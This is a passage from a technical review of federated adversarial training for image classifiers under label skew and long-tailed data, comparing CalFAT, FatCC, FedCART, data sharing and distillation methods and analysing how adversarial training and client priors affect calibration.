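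| | β = 0.05 | β = 0.2 | β = 0.3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| CalFAT, AutoAttack, skew results | 25.66% | 26.32% | 26.84% |
| CalFAT, AutoAttack, ablation | 20.35% | 22.96% | 23.21% |
| CalFAT, CW, skew results | 23.55% | 27.25% | 27.76% |
| Best other method, AutoAttack, skew results | 23.81% | 25.97% | 24.75% |

At β = 0.05, the higher AutoAttack figure is also 2 points above the accuracy against CW, although AutoAttack should be the harder test. The lower figures look more plausible. They fit well with the 22.91% that Chen and colleagues report at β = 0.1, whereas the higher series would drop by about 3 points there and then rise again. If the lower figures are right, CalFAT is less robust than FedGAIRAT and even plain FedPGD at all three levels of skew. But the figures for the other methods come from the same table as the higher series and could be too high for the same reason.

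The remaining discrepancies are small. For 100 clients, Chen and colleagues report CalFAT's natural accuracy as 41.23% in the text and 40.69% in the table. Their stated gains on SVHN differ from the tabulated ones by about a tenth of a point. They also say on the conference checklist that they don't report error bars, but the main tables give standard deviations over five runs, mostly between 0.05 and 0.2 points. Such small deviations are surprising if every run used a new random split, because accuracy at β = 0.1 depends heavily on which client gets which classes. If all five runs shared one split, the deviations measure only the randomness of training, and a lead of 0.3 or 0.4 points against CW or AutoAttack could easily reverse on another split.

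## Correcting features, the classifier and missing classes

A logit offset accounts for how common each class is at a client, but it adds no information about what the classes look like. Suppose a network extracts nearly the same features $h$ from images of deer and horses. The difference between the two logits, $(w_{\text{deer}}-w_{\text{horse}})^{\top}h$, is then nearly the same for all of these images. Adding a constant to it can switch the network from classifying them all as horses to classifying them all as deer, but it can't separate the two classes. Separating them requires better features, and a client with few or no deer images has little data to learn those features from.

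Several later methods therefore give the clients or the server a substitute for the missing images, such as average features, gradients, a pool of real images or the predictions of a trained model. These methods often raise natural accuracy substantially. Accuracy against AutoAttack rises less on CIFAR-10, mostly by three to five points, although one method gains about 19 to 28 points over plain federated adversarial training on simpler images of digits and clothing.

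### Pulling features toward shared averages

Qiao, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Logit Calibration and Feature Contrast for Robust Federated Learning on Non-IID Data*, combine a logit correction with a loss on the features. Their method, FatCC, is meant for clients with different class mixes. The correction multiplies each logit by a weight that depends on the class's share of the current batch:

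$$w_c=a\,\Big(1-\frac{n_c}{B}\Big)^{b}.$$

Here $n_c$ is the number of images of class $c$ in a batch of $B$, and $a$ and $b$ are settings that Qiao and colleagues tune for each data set. The client computes the cross-entropy of the weighted logits $w_cz_c$ on attacked images.

For the feature loss, each client averages the feature vectors of its images class by class and sends these averages to the server along with its parameters. The server averages them again over the clients and returns one global vector $g_c$ per class. For an attacked image with features $h$ and correct class $y$, the client adds the following term to its loss:

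$$\ell_{feat}=-\log\frac{\exp\big(\cos(h,g_y)/\tau\big)}{\sum_{c}\exp\big(\cos(h,g_c)/\tau\big)},\qquad \tau=0.07 .$$

The cosine measures how closely two vectors point in the same direction. The loss falls as the image's features turn toward the global vector of their own class and away from the others.

This is the cross-entropy of a second classifier whose weight vectors are the $g_c$, which stay fixed during the client's training step. If a client has no deer images, the deer vector still appears in the sum, so training keeps the features of the client's cat images away from those of other clients' deer images. A logit offset, by contrast, almost removes a missing class from the loss. But a single deer vector captures little of the variation among deer images, and as local training changes the feature extractor, the vector may no longer match the features that deer images would have.

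Sending the class averages adds little communication. In Qiao and colleagues' CIFAR-10 experiments with ResNet-18, the ten averages total 5,120 numbers, while the network has more than 11 million parameters. They call the averages privacy-friendly because the features are averaged twice, but the server receives each client's averages before combining them. If a client has only one image of a class, the average it sends is that image's feature vector. The averages also reveal which classes a client has. Qiao and colleagues object that CalFAT's use of class priors may breach privacy, but CalFAT's clients never send their class counts, so FatCC discloses more.

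The ablation uses five clients and a Dirichlet parameter of 0.5. It uses a tenth of the training images from MNIST (handwritten digits) and a fifth of those from CIFAR-10. Robust accuracy is the mean over five attacks, from FGSM to AutoAttack.

| | MNIST, natural | MNIST, robust | CIFAR-10, natural | CIFAR-10, robust |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FedPGD | 72.96% | 24.02% | 23.94% | 18.99% |
| Feature loss only | 94.48% | 37.64% | 33.70% | 23.05% |
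| Logit weights only | 95.60% | 41.81% | 35.40% | 24.13% |
| Both | 96.74% | 51.52% | 43.10% | 25.38% |

The feature loss and the logit weights each help on their own, and the logit weights help slightly more. On CIFAR-10, the feature loss alone raises natural accuracy by 9.8 points and the logit weights alone by 11.5. Together they raise it by 19.2, which is close to the sum. The gains in robust accuracy overlap more (4.1 and 5.1 points separately, 6.4 together). Against AutoAttack alone, the complete method raises accuracy on CIFAR-10 only from 17.74% to 20.78%. The gains are far larger on simpler images, from 4.44% to 23.38% on MNIST and from 20.02% to 46.82% on Fashion-MNIST, a set of small clothing images.

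FatCC's gains may have little to do with label skew. With evenly distributed labels, it raised natural accuracy on CIFAR-10 from 27.34% to 45.54%, almost as large a gain as with skewed labels. Its gain against AutoAttack was 4.2 points, larger than with skewed labels. CalFAT's gain in natural accuracy, by contrast, disappeared when labels were evenly distributed.

The tuning results suggest another cause. On Fashion-MNIST, the complete method with $a=b=1$ had a natural accuracy of 38.62%, against 37.72% for FedPGD. Raising $a$ to 5 while leaving $b$ at 1 increased natural accuracy to 68.88%. Because $a$ multiplies all logits alike, it cannot favour rare classes. It does make the gradients larger, so it probably acts much like a higher learning rate on models that had not finished training. However, robust accuracy was already about 12 points higher than FedPGD's at $a=b=1$, without this scaling.

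The weights may also fail to correct skew, because their effect depends on the sign of the logit. At $a=10$ and $b=5$, the values chosen for CIFAR-10, a class absent from the batch has a weight of 10, and a class that fills half of it has a weight of 0.31. A logit of −0.5 for the absent class is scaled to −5, so its probability is already tiny and training does little to lower it further. But a logit of 3 for the common class is scaled to only about 0.9, so the network has to raise it further to fit that class's images. The weights depend on labels and can't be applied at deployment, where the raised logits favour the common class.

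### Classes that are rare everywhere

A data set can also be uneven as a whole. The class prior of the pooled data is the average of the clients' priors, weighted by how much data each has:

$$p(y)=\sum_i \frac{n_i}{n}\,p_i(y).$$

Client skew means that the $p_i(y)$ differ between clients. An overall long tail means that $p(y)$ is uneven, with a few common classes and many rare ones. Either can occur without the other, as in these examples of two clients with equal amounts of data.

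| | Share of class A, client 1 | Share of class A, client 2 | Share of class A, pooled |
|---|---|---|---|
| Client skew only | 90% | 10% | 50% |
| Long tail only | 90% | 90% | 90% |
| Both | 99% | 81% | 90% |

Most experiments on federated adversarial training divide a balanced data set unevenly, so a class that is rare at one client is common at another. In Chen and colleagues' default split of CIFAR-10, one client has all 5,000 deer images and can learn the class from them. When the clients' combined data is long-tailed, no client has that many examples of a rare class.

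Qin, Zhou and colleagues (2026) describe *FedCART* as the first systematic study of federated adversarial training on long-tailed data. They attribute the loss of accuracy to skewed features and to a classifier that separates the classes poorly, and propose a separate remedy for each. An online summary gives the method's formulas and scores, but it contradicts itself in places, so its numbers may be unreliable.

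The model has one shared feature extractor and two classifiers that use its features. A round proceeds as follows:

1. The server sends the extractor, the main classifier and the auxiliary classifier to the clients.
2. Each client trains on its unaltered images and on PGD examples. An alignment loss also pulls together the features of unaltered and attacked images with the same label. It counts for more when the attack changes a larger share of the client's predictions.
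3. For each class it has, the client computes the average gradient of its loss with respect to the auxiliary classifier's weights. It sends these averages, called gradient prototypes, along with its model.
4. The server averages the models and the prototypes. It then creates the same number of artificial feature vectors for every class and adjusts them until they produce gradients close to the averaged prototypes.
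5. The server retrains the auxiliary classifier on these balanced artificial features.

The final model uses the extractor with the auxiliary classifier and discards the main one, which local training has biased toward common classes.

A gradient can replace features because, in a linear classifier, an image of class $c$ produces a gradient on its own class's weight vector that is a multiple of the image's features $h$, namely $-(1-q_c)h$. The average over a client's images of that class is therefore a negative weighted sum of their features, with the most weight on the images that the auxiliary classifier classifies worst. FatCC instead sends an unweighted average of the features. The artificial set has balanced class counts, but it contains no more information about a rare class than the clients' gradients do. Many different sets of features can also produce the same average gradient, so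 the artificial features need not resemble real ones.

Prototypes also require clients to send much more data when there are many classes. Each class's prototype covers the weight vectors of all classes, so the total size grows with the square of the number of classes. With 512 features and a single-layer classifier, a client that has every class would send 51,200 numbers for ten classes and 5.12 million for 100 classes, which is almost half the number of parameters in ResNet-18.

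The averaging formula also causes a problem for classes that few clients have, because it weights each prototype by the client's share of all the data rather than its share of the class. If only one of five equal clients has a class and the others contribute zero, the averaged gradient shrinks to a fifth of its size, and the server would build features for a class that seems easier than it is. Averaging only over clients that have the class removes the problem. FatCC avoids the shrinkage because a cosine does not depend on the length of a vector.

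### What the server's retraining adds

The experiments use five clients, 150 rounds with one local epoch each, and a Dirichlet parameter of 0.5. The most common class has 50 times as many images as the rarest. If class sizes fall geometrically, as they usually do in such data sets, the long-tailed CIFAR-10 has 5,000 images in its largest class, 100 in its smallest and about 14,000 in all. The table shows the results when Qin and colleagues remove one part of the method at a time.

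| Long-tailed CIFAR-10 | Natural | PGD-20 | AutoAttack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Complete method | 67.24% | 32.57% | 27.90% |
| Without the alignment loss | 66.04% | 29.33% | 26.12% |
| Without the loss on unaltered images | 49.91% | 32.54% | 26.98% |
| Without the auxiliary classifier | 49.98% | 28.30% | 25.69% |
| Without the server's retraining | 40.95% | 24.58% | 23.48% |
| Without the loss on attacked images | 79.08% | 0.00% | 0.00% |

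Retraining the classifier matters most. It adds 26.3 points of natural accuracy, 8.0 points against PGD-20 and 4.4 against AutoAttack, so it mainly helps the model recognize unaltered images. The feature alignment loss adds 1.2 points of natural accuracy and 3.2 against PGD-20, so its main benefit is resistance to attacks.

Keeping two classifiers raises natural accuracy by 17 points. A single classifier would have to serve both purposes, and each round of local training would presumably bring back the bias that the server had just removed. Including the loss on unaltered images raises natural accuracy by a similar amount and does not reduce robustness here. CalFAT trains only on attacked images, so part of FedCART's lead in natural accuracy may come from this extra loss rather than from its treatment of rare classes.

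The method can also use other forms of local adversarial training. With TRADES, adding FedCART raised natural accuracy from 41.59% to 65.48%.

### Why equal priors did not suffice

In theory, CalFAT's offset should also work under a long tail. Each client removes its own priors from the logits, so all clients train toward scores that treat the classes as equally common, whatever the distribution of the pooled data. The summary of *FedCART* reports two very different results for CalFAT on long-tailed data. In a diagnostic test, CalFAT's natural accuracy fell to 35.99%, from 67.26% on balanced data, and its robust accuracy fell to about 8%. In the main comparison on long-tailed CIFAR-10, it scored 61.25% on unaltered images and 30.04% against PGD-20. The diagnostic test may have used harsher settings, but the summary does not specify any.

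The main comparison also includes FedFAT, which appears to be federated adversarial training without a correction for class frequencies. The last column averages the results under FGSM, CW, PGD-20 and AutoAttack.

| Long-tailed CIFAR-10 | Natural | PGD-20 | Average of four attacks |
|---|---|---|---|
| FedFAT | 40.16% | 24.69% | 24.71% |
| CalFAT | 61.25% | 30.04% | 25.98% |
| FedCART | 66.12% | 32.47% | 31.71% |

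CalFAT changes only the clients' losses, and this raises natural accuracy from 40% to 61%, closing most of the gap. It does less well on robustness. If FGSM was no stronger than PGD-20, as is usual, CalFAT's average accuracy under CW and AutoAttack was at most 22%. The same pattern appears on balanced data.

The results by class size support the claim that the offset fails on rare classes even less. On a long-tailed CIFAR-100, *FedCART* groups the classes by their number of training images. Each cell gives natural accuracy, then accuracy against PGD-20.

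| Long-tailed CIFAR-100 | FedFAT | CalFAT | FedCART |
|---|---|---|---|
| Medium classes (about 45 to 150 images) | 30.81 / 10.17% | 37.35 / 13.61% | 39.51 / 15.34% |
| Rare classes (fewer than 45 images) | 9.73 / 2.42% | 25.90 / 8.99% | 26.06 / 9.09% |

On the rarest classes, FedCART beats CalFAT by less than 0.2 points on both measures. The offset alone provides nearly all the improvement over FedFAT on these classes. Both methods still misclassify about three quarters of the unaltered images in them, which suggests that a shortage of examples is now a bigger obstacle than the wrong priors.

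The offset gives each image of a rare class more weight without making the images more representative of that class. Suppose a client has 999 images of class A and one of class B, and the network gives both classes equal logits. If the offset uses the client's own class frequencies, each image of A pulls A's logit up with a gradient of 0.001, while the image of B pulls B's logit up with a gradient of 0.999. The one image of B then has as much influence as all the images of A combined, and the network can lower its loss by memorizing it. Menon and colleagues' consistency proof doesn't apply here because it assumes unlimited data.

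One remedy is to use the class frequencies of the pooled data instead of each client's own. If A makes up 90% of the pooled data, each image of A in the example has a gradient of 0.1 and the image of B has a gradient of 0.9, which is less than 1% of the total for A. *Global Balanced Experts for Federated Long-Tailed Learning* (2023) found that, in ordinary federated training on long-tailed data, several standard rebalancing methods improved little on FedAvg when each client used its own class frequencies, and did better with global ones. But a global offset requires the clients' combined class counts and doesn't correct differences between clients. It also has no effect on a balanced data set such as CIFAR-10, so the finding isn't evidence against CalFAT's local offsets in the setting for which Chen and colleagues designed them.

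Client-side and server-side corrections can also work together. *FedNPC* (2026) compares them in ordinary federated training on long-tailed versions of the CIFAR data sets. Correcting the classifier at the server generally worked better than correcting it at the clients, but the best results came from combining its server-side method with BALMS, a client-side method built on the balanced softmax, which is equivalent to a logit offset. FedCART's ablation does not test a logit offset together with server retraining. Its 26-point gain from retraining is relative to a model with no correction for class frequencies, and an offset would probably supply much of that gain with less computation.

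Centralized adversarial training gives some reason to expect this, since Yue and colleagues found that a simple offset did about as well as the much more elaborate RoBal. In federated training, clients' features also drift apart. FedCART's alignment loss may help with that, but a rare class would still be rare even if the clients' images were pooled.

### Giving every client some of every class

The most direct remedy for a missing class is to give the client real images of it. Dang and colleagues set aside a fifth of the CIFAR-10 training set, 1,000 images per class, as a shared pool and divided the other 40,000 images among the clients. In their main result, "40% data sharing" means that each of the five clients received 40% of this pool, or 4,000 images (400 per class), in addition to about 8,000 images of its own two classes. The clients then trained as before, sending only parameters.

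They varied the amount from nothing to the whole pool, measuring robust accuracy against FGSM.

| Share of the pool | Images per class | Natural | FGSM |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0 | 26.67% | 24.54% |
| 10% | 100 | 62.40% | 50.92% |
| 40% | 400 | 70.09% | 54.79% |
| 80% | 800 | 75.29% | 51.51% |
| 100% | 1,000 | 73.77% | 56.16% |

On both measures, the first 100 images per class provide more than 80% of the gain seen at 400, and gains beyond that point are small and irregular. Robust accuracy is lower at 80% than at 40%, so differences of a few points between neighbouring settings are probably due to chance. With even labels, five clients reached 80.76% natural accuracy and 63.07% accuracy against FGSM, but those runs lasted 100 rounds and the sharing runs only 50. Dang and colleagues compare their results with a lower even-label score of 66.23%, which came from ten clients.

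Dang and colleagues also tested ten clients with a single class each. A logit offset can do almost nothing in this case, because each client's corrected loss is near zero from the start and its images hardly change the network. Without sharing, natural accuracy was 10.97%, about chance. With 500 shared images per class, it rose to 67.42%, and accuracy against FGSM rose from 1.61% to 41.18%. But each client then had 5,000 shared images and only about 4,000 of its own. They did not train a model on the shared images alone, so it is unclear how much the clients' own data contributed.

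The robust accuracy figures are probably too high. The evaluation added random noise to the attacked images before classifying them, which disrupts the attacker's changes, and the attacks did not account for this noise. Some robust scores exceed the same model's natural accuracy. With ten clients and even labels, for example, the model scored 77% under PGD and 66.23% on unaltered images. The evaluation did not include AutoAttack.

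Dang and colleagues report that sharing images beats CalFAT at β = 0.1, reaching 68.52% natural accuracy compared with 64.69%. Its accuracy against FGSM is 50.17% in their text and 54.66% in their table, while CalFAT's is 35.02%. However, they trained a ResNet-18, and the CalFAT scores match those that Chen and colleagues obtained with a much smaller network. With ResNet-18, CalFAT reached 76.73% natural accuracy without sharing any images.

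Nobody measured the loss of privacy from sharing the pool. In the experiment the pool came from the CIFAR-10 training set, as if a public collection with the right classes already existed. If five hospitals had to fill it themselves, each would share an average of 2,000 labelled scans with the other participants. Some hospitals would have to share more than others, because a balanced pool needs as many images of a rare disease as of a common one, and only a few hospitals may have images of the rare disease. A pool of 100 images per class would reduce the total to 1,000 and keep most of the benefit.

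### Learning from another model's predictions

A client can also learn about missing classes from the predictions of another model, a technique called knowledge distillation. The model being trained is the student, and the model it imitates is the teacher. If the teacher gives class $c$ a probability of $t_c$ on some image, training the student to match it changes the gradient on the student's logit to

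$$\frac{\partial \ell}{\partial z_c}=q_c-t_c .$$

With an ordinary label, $t_c$ is zero for every wrong class, so each image a client has pushes down the logit of a missing class. If the teacher instead gives a photograph of a cat a 0.04 probability of being a deer, the push stops when the student's probability falls to 0.04, and below that the gradient pushes the logit back up. This gives the client information that labels don't contain, about how much each of its cats resembles a deer, but the client still has no images of deer to train on.

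The global model can serve as the teacher without extra communication, since every client already receives it. *Towards Communication-Efficient Adversarial Federated Learning for Robust Edge Intelligence* (Qiao, Adhikary and colleagues, 2025) describes an earlier method, DBFAT, that does this by aligning each local model's logits on attacked images with the global model's logits on the unaltered ones. This is meant to reduce both client drift and sensitivity to attacks. But the global model is an average of models from skewed clients, so if it can no longer recognize a class, its predictions can't restore that class.

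The 2025 paper uses a better teacher, a pre-trained robust model that every client holds and never updates. Its method, PM-AFL++, has three parts. The first trains the student to match the teacher's predictions on unaltered images. The second generates PGD examples against the student and trains the student's predictions on them to match the teacher's predictions on the unaltered originals. The third aligns the student's predictions on attacked images with the current global model's predictions on unaltered ones, much as DBFAT does.

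To get more varied targets from limited data, the client also blends pairs of images, $\hat x=\lambda x_1+(1-\lambda)x_2$, with a random $\lambda$ between 0 and 1. Write $T$ for the teacher's predicted probabilities and $S$ for the student's. The loss on unaltered images is

$$\begin{aligned}\ell_{nat}={}&\mathrm{KL}\big(\lambda T(x_1)+(1-\lambda)T(x_2),\;\lambda S(x_1)+(1-\lambda)S(x_2)\big)\\&+\mathrm{KL}\big(T(\hat x),\,S(\hat x)\big),\end{aligned}$$

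where KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence. The first term matches the blended predictions and the second matches the predictions on the blended image. In the adversarial loss, the student's inputs are the attacked images and their blend, while the teacher's inputs stay the same. Only the student's parameters go to the server.

Qiao and colleagues compare the versions on CIFAR-10 at β = 0.1. FedAvg and FedPGD train a network with 11.69 million parameters for 200 rounds, while the distillation methods train one with 0.30 million parameters for 150 rounds.

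| | Natural | AutoAttack |
|---|---|---|
| FedAvg, no adversarial training | 63.58% | 0.00% |
| FedPGD | 28.82% | 17.22% |
| Distillation on unaltered images | 56.78% | 3.20% |
| Distillation on attacked images | 45.64% | 15.82% |
| PM-AFL, both kinds of distillation | 45.76% | 18.74% |
| PM-AFL++ | 47.88% | 20.22% |

A robust teacher does not make its student robust if the student is trained only on unaltered images. Qiao and colleagues added unaltered images to distillation on attacked images to improve natural accuracy. Natural accuracy hardly changed, but accuracy against AutoAttack rose by 2.9 points. Blending and alignment with the global model then added about 2 points of natural accuracy and 1.5 points of robust accuracy.

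PM-AFL++ beats FedPGD by 19 points on unaltered images and by 3 points against AutoAttack, while each client sends about a fiftieth as many numbers over all of training. FedPGD was not run with the small network, so the comparison doesn't isolate the value of the teacher. FedPGD's accuracy on unaltered images is also much lower than the 47% that Chen and colleagues obtained at the same β with a different network and split.

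A larger concern is that a teacher that is accurate and robust on all ten classes has normally learned from images of all ten, so somebody must already have gathered the balanced data that the clients lack. PM-AFL++ therefore makes sense for phones and other small devices that cannot run the teacher in everyday use, although they must still run it during training. It is much less useful to hospitals that join a federation because no existing model recognizes the diseases they treat.

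## Why one robust model cannot give every client correct probabilities

Better features, balanced classifiers and teacher models all improve the global model, but every client still receives the same one. Under label skew, no single model can give all the clients correct probabilities. A classifier's output depends only on the input, so two clients that enter the same image get the same probabilities. The correct probabilities, $p_i(y\mid x)$, also depend on how common each class is at client $i$.

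### The size of the unavoidable error

Write $q(y\mid x)$ for the probability that the global model gives class $y$. For any two clients,

$$|q(y\mid x)-p_1(y\mid x)|+|q(y\mid x)-p_2(y\mid x)|\;\ge\;|p_1(y\mid x)-p_2(y\mid x)| .$$

In the earlier two-client example, the correct probability of class A for the same input is 0.947 at the first client and 0.182 at the second. These differ by 76.6 percentage points, so any shared model is wrong by at least 38.3 points at one of the two clients. A model corrected to equal priors gives A a probability of 0.667. It is underconfident by 28 points at the first client and overconfident by 48.5 points at the second, where it also predicts the less likely class.

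Chen and colleagues' lemma establishes only that the clients' correct probabilities differ for some input, which might never occur. But the same proof also rules out probabilities that agree everywhere except on inputs with zero probability, so the correct probabilities must differ on inputs that do occur.

The two clients' correct probabilities differ less for clearer inputs. If an input is 10,000 times as likely under A as under B, the correct probabilities of A are 0.99999 for one client and 0.9991 for the other, so one model can serve both well.

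A test on pooled data does not reveal the problem. If the two clients hold equal amounts of data, the model's 0.667 is exactly right for the pool.

### Why the calibration error can still be zero

Expected calibration error (ECE) is low when average confidence is close to accuracy within each confidence bin, even if the probabilities for individual inputs are wrong. One model can have a low ECE at several clients at once.

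For example, suppose there are only two kinds of input. Two thirds of class A examples and one third of class B examples are of the first kind, and the rest are of the second. The equal-prior model predicts A for the first kind and B for the second, always with 66.7% confidence. The results at the client with 90% class A are as follows.

| | Share of the client's data | Prediction | Confidence | Accuracy |
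|---|---|---|---|---|
| First kind | 63.3% | A | 66.7% | 94.7% |
| Second kind | 36.7% | B | 66.7% | 18.2% |
| All inputs | 100% | | 66.7% | 66.7% |

All predictions have the same confidence and fall into one bin, where the two errors cancel. The ECE is therefore zero, although the model's probability is wrong for every input. By symmetry, the ECE is also zero at the other client. Temperature scaling would change nothing, because no other temperature gives a lower cross-entropy. Computing the calibration error separately for each predicted class would reveal the errors.

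The cancellation works for any class mix if, at each confidence level, the model is right equally often on images of every class. Real classifiers do not meet this condition, and adversarial training probably moves them further from it. Hesse, Bağcı and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Accuracy*, compared ordinary and adversarially trained versions of 11 ImageNet models. Their class balance score, which falls when accuracy and average confidence vary more between classes, dropped from 0.80 to 0.78 with adversarial training. A client whose data comes mostly from classes on which the model is overconfident will have a higher ECE than the pooled data. Every client could still have a low ECE, but that would not show that any client gets correct probabilities.

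### Adding the client's prior back

The way around the impossibility is to let the deployed model depend on the client. Suppose the global model's probabilities are correct for equal priors, so that $q(y\mid x)$ is proportional to $p(x\mid y)$ at any given input. Putting $q$ in place of $p(x\mid y)$ in Bayes' rule gives

$$p_i(y\mid x)=\frac{q(y\mid x)\,p_i(y)}{\sum_c q(c\mid x)\,p_i(c)}=\sigma^y\big(f_\theta(x)+\log p_i\big).$$

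Each client adds the logarithm of its own class frequencies to the global model's logits. *CalFAT* uses the same offset in training and drops it at deployment. In the example, the offset changes the model's odds of 2 to 1 to the correct odds for each client, which are 18 to 1 at the first and 2 to 9 at the second. The clients need no further training and do not have to reveal their class counts.

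If the global model is correct for some other class mix $p_g$, the offset is $\log p_i-\log p_g$. For a model trained by plain FedAvg under skewed labels, $p_g is unknown, and there may be no class mix for which the averaged model is correct. The repair therefore suits models trained with a logit offset better than uncorrected ones.

The client also has to know how common the classes will be when it uses the model. The frequencies in its training data may be different, for instance if a hospital collected extra scans of a rare disease. If the first client still assumes 90% A when the true share has fallen to 50%, it gives A a probability of 0.947 instead of 0.667, so adding the prior causes a 28-point error that the plain global model would not have made. If the true share is 80%, the correct probability is 0.889 and the error is only 6 points.

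A recent labelled sample can provide a usable estimate of the shares of common classes. With 100 labels and a true share of 10% for class B, the standard error of the estimated share is 3 percentage points. In the example, estimates of 7% and 13% would give class A probabilities of 0.964 and 0.930, both within 2 points of the correct value. Shares are harder to estimate for classes missing from a client's data. A client with no deer images needs a small positive constant in place of the zero share, and the value of that constant is a guess about how often deer will appear at deployment.

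The formula also assumes that images of a class look alike at every client, which may not hold under attack. Clients that add different offsets deploy different classifiers, and an attacker who targets each one will alter images of the same class differently. An offset that is right for unaltered images may then be wrong for attacked ones.

### The offset moves the decision boundary

Without an offset, the model predicts A whenever A's logit is higher than B's. With its offset, the first client predicts A unless B's logit is more than 2.197 higher, while the second predicts A only if A's logit is more than 2.197 higher. Robust accuracy depends on how far images lie from the boundary between the two predictions, so it has to be measured again for each client.

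Suppose an attack can change the difference between the logits by 1 in either direction. An image of class A whose A logit is 0.693 higher is vulnerable under the global model, because the attack can make the B logit higher. The same image is safe at the first client, where the offset favors A. An image of class B whose B logit is 2.5 higher is safe under the global model, but at the first client, an attack that reduces this difference to 1.5 changes the prediction to A because the offset is larger than 1.5. The offset therefore protects the client's common class at the expense of its rare one.

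Since 90% of the first client's images belong to class A, the model's overall robust accuracy there would probably rise, but this would not necessarily mean that the model resists attacks better. A model that predicts A for every image scores 90% at that client with or without an attack, so a fair test should also measure robust accuracy for each class.

The attack has to target the model with the offset included. An attack computed on the global model may aim at a class that the client almost never predicts, which makes the client look more robust than it is. An attacker may not know the client's class frequencies, but it is safer to test as if they do. *CalFAT* reports robust accuracies for the model without the offset, so these results don't show how robust the model is when clients restore it.

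### What adversarial training should do to confidence

The repair also needs a network whose probabilities are correct for equal priors to begin with, and adversarial training may prevent this. Ledda, Scodeller and colleagues (2024), in *On the Robustness of Adversarial Training Against Uncertainty Attacks*, analyse a case with two classes. Let $p$ be the correct probability of class A for an input and $r$ the probability the model gives it. Suppose an attack can lower the probability of the correct class by an amount $b$. The average training loss is then

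$$-p\log(r-b)-(1-p)\log(1-r-b),$$

and setting its derivative with respect to $r$ to zero gives

$$r=(1-2b)\,p+b .$$

The model's probability for the unaltered image moves from the correct value toward one half. With $b=0.2$, a correct probability of 0.667 becomes 0.6, and an image that certainly belongs to A gets a probability of only 0.8. Label smoothing, which trains on softened labels instead of zeros and ones, produces the same formula.

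The direction of the effect depends on the derivation's assumption about the attack, which is that $b$ stays fixed while the model's confidence changes. If the attack instead lowers the log-odds of the correct class by 1, whatever the model's confidence, minimizing the loss gives a probability of 0.77 when the correct one is 0.667, so the model is overconfident. Ledda and colleagues note that their analysis covers only two classes and assumes that training reaches an equilibrium.

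Either version causes problems for the training offset. In the example, CalFAT's clients all train toward 0.667 once each removes its own offset, but only if training leads each client to its correct $p_i(y\mid x)$. If an attack lowers the correct class's probability by 0.2 at both clients, they train toward 0.27 and 0.80 instead. If it lowers the log-odds by 1, the targets are 0.84 and 0.47. These figures are only illustrations, since a real attack's strength varies between images and clients. They suggest that adversarial training can bring back some of the disagreement the offset removes, which may be another reason why the offset improves robust accuracy less than natural accuracy.

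### Measurements on unaltered and attacked images

Most adversarially trained models are underconfident on unaltered images. Ledda and colleagues tested 23 models from RobustBench, a public benchmark of robust classifiers, on 8,000 images per data set. They used a signed ECE, which is positive when accuracy exceeds confidence. (The printed formula has the opposite sign, but the plotted curves agree with this reading.) Twenty-one models were underconfident, by 6 to 39 points, and the other two were overconfident by about 1 point.

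They also used PGD to raise or lower the models' confidence rather than to cause errors. The table shows the signed gap in percentage points for five of the models.

| Data and model | Unaltered | Attack raises confidence | Attack lowers confidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, ResNet-50 | +9 | −6 | +22 |
| CIFAR-10, ResNet-18 with augmented data | +39 | +29 | +44 |
| ImageNet, ResNet-50 | +6 | −20 | +20 |
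| ImageNet, ResNet-50 trained on single-step attacks | −1 | −28 | +11 |
| ImageNet, ConvNeXt-L | +16 | +2 | +24 |

The ResNet-18 stays underconfident even when an attacker tries to raise its confidence. This makes it hard to manipulate, but its confidence is a poor indicator of its accuracy. Overconfident and underconfident bins can cancel in a signed average, so the ordinary ECE may be larger than these gaps.

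*Robust Models are less Over-Confident* (Grabinski, Gavrikov and colleagues, 2022) compared 71 robust models with ordinarily trained networks of the same architectures. The robust models were less overconfident on both unaltered and attacked images, with overconfidence defined as average confidence on wrong predictions. By this definition, a model can become less overconfident simply by lowering its confidence in every prediction, including correct ones. Adversarial training was also not always the only difference between the models, because the ordinary networks were trained without external data even when their robust counterparts had used some.

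On CIFAR-10, Grabinski and colleagues report an average ECE of 0.67 for the ordinary models and 0.19 for the robust ones on unaltered images. These values are hard to believe because most of the ordinary models are about 95% accurate, and a model with that accuracy that is overconfident in every bin cannot have an ECE above 0.05. The comparison is better evidence that the robust models have a lower ECE than of how much lower it is. Grabinski and colleagues also say that robust models are not always better calibrated on unaltered data.

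The matched ImageNet models of Hesse and colleagues showed a slight difference in the opposite direction. On unaltered images, the average calibration error was 0.0056 for the ordinary models and 0.0068 for the adversarially trained ones, but the statistical support for this difference was weak ($p<0.2$). Their measure combines the ECE with a second calibration measure, so these values can't be compared with an ordinary ECE. Across all 326 models in their study, they found no statistically significant correlation between adversarial robustness and calibration error. Together, the three sets of measurements suggest that adversarial training usually lowers confidence, but that whether this improves calibration depends on how overconfident the model would otherwise have been.

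Attacks lower a model's accuracy, so its confidence must also be lower on attacked images to be calibrated. The CIFAR-10 ResNet-50 in the table has a natural accuracy of 87% and an average confidence of about 78%. Its robust accuracy on the benchmark is 49%, so its average confidence under such an attack would have to fall to about 49% to match. Grabinski and colleagues found that robust models had a higher average ECE on images attacked with PGD, at 0.27, than on unaltered ones. A temperature that corrects underconfidence on unaltered images also raises confidence on attacked images, where it may already be too high.

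Even so, a robust model's confidence is a much better indicator of errors under attack than an ordinary model's. One way to measure this is the probability that a correct prediction has higher confidence than a wrong one, where 0.5 is no better than chance. For two ordinary networks, this probability was 0.90 and 0.93 on unaltered images but only 0.09 and 0.28 under PGD attack, so they were usually more confident when wrong. Four robust networks with the same two architectures scored between 0.85 and 0.90 on unaltered images and above 0.95 under PGD attack.

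Confidence errors also vary with how easily an image can be attacked. In *Improving Calibration through the Relationship with Adversarial Robustness*, Qin, Wang and colleagues (2020) searched for the smallest change to each test image that altered an ordinary network's prediction. They sorted the images into ten equal groups by the size of that change and measured each group's ECE on the unaltered images. On CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, the network was more overconfident on easily attacked images, and its ECE was close to zero on the images hardest to attack. The general trend was the same on ImageNet, except that the most easily attacked group was relatively well calibrated.

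The result shows that a single average can hide large errors near the decision boundary, but not that adversarial training would fix the problem, because these networks had none. Qin, Wang and colleagues soften the training labels separately for each group, lowering the target probability of the correct class when confidence exceeds accuracy on validation images. A federated version would be difficult because a client's prior moves its boundary, which changes which images are easy to attack. Many clients would also have too few validation images of their rare classes to estimate accuracy in ten groups.

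### When an underconfident network meets a strong prior

Underconfidence makes the restored prior too influential. The table continues the two-client example, using the formula with $b=0.2$ for the underconfident network.

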